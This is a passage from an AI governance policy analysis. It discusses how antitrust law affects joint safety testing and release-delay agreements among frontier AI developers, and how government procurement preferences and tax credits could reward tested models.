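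Governments could start by accepting the same documents and security arrangements and sharing the results of ordinary tests, keeping separate only the tests that rely on secrets. This would save staff time, but it would shorten the wait only if those tests could run at the same time as the others.

### Antitrust and joint testing

Developers that want to share the cost of testing may worry about competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harms. A company that loses a private antitrust lawsuit generally must pay three times the loss it caused. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of such a lawsuit can deter joint safety work even when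 it would be legal.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. A shared test of dangerous capabilities would probably be easy to defend, since it saves each company money and does not limit what it sells. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention, though they may simply have wanted to protect their secrets.

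An agreement to delay releases is much riskier. If developers promised each other not to launch any model until it had passed a test, a court could view them as competitors restricting supply. Yet this is the agreement that would solve the coordination problem in the two-developer game, so legal doubt can block voluntary adoption where a promise between rivals would help most.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the doubt by issuing new guidance to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's current chair, voted against the withdrawal. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, although that takes more work.

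An existing law on joint research limits antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary pauses after developers discover a dangerous capability, with outside review and a time limit. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

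Incumbents could use safety as a cover for slowing competition. An agreement to wait 30 days for tests could also let them coordinate launch dates and keep older models on sale at higher prices. An exemption from antitrust law should therefore cover only the exchange of safety information and delays that an independent body has approved. Several leading developers called for a slower pace in September 2026, and they would need this protection before they could safely agree on one. A mandate largely avoids the problem because companies that wait to comply with the law have made no agreement with their rivals.

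### Government as a customer

A government can also reward testing through what it buys. Arbel proposes that companies with a strong safety record receive priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research.

In the two-developer game, a government preference for buying tested models matters when only one firm adopts testing. Suppose the government moves contracts worth 3.5 from the untested firm to the tested one. The lone adopter's loss falls from 9 to 5.5, and its rival loses 1.5 instead of gaining 2. If each firm thinks the other is as likely to adopt as not, adopting and not adopting are equally attractive, as they were with the 3.5 subsidy to each firm. If both firms adopt, the government moves no contracts, and its only cost is any higher prices it pays for tested models.

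The preference works only if government business is large enough to matter to developers and the government is willing to take it away. An agency that has built its software around one company's model may find switching too expensive. Officials could also use their buying power for purposes unrelated to safety. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. After seeing such a dispute, a company might wonder whether good test results would protect its contracts. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make the reward more reliable.

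Arbel also suggests a tax credit for customers who use certified AI systems, with 10% as an example. For a model that brings in $10 billion a year, that would cost the public $1 billion, about 12 times the $80 million that the wait costs the developer. A credit of 0.8% would cover the cost of the wait. The larger credit could make Heijmans's warning relevant, since developers would have a strong reason to obtain the certificate even if the test were poor. Its advantage is that foreign developers that want American customers would have the same incentive to take the test, even if no American law could require them to take it before launching elsewhere.
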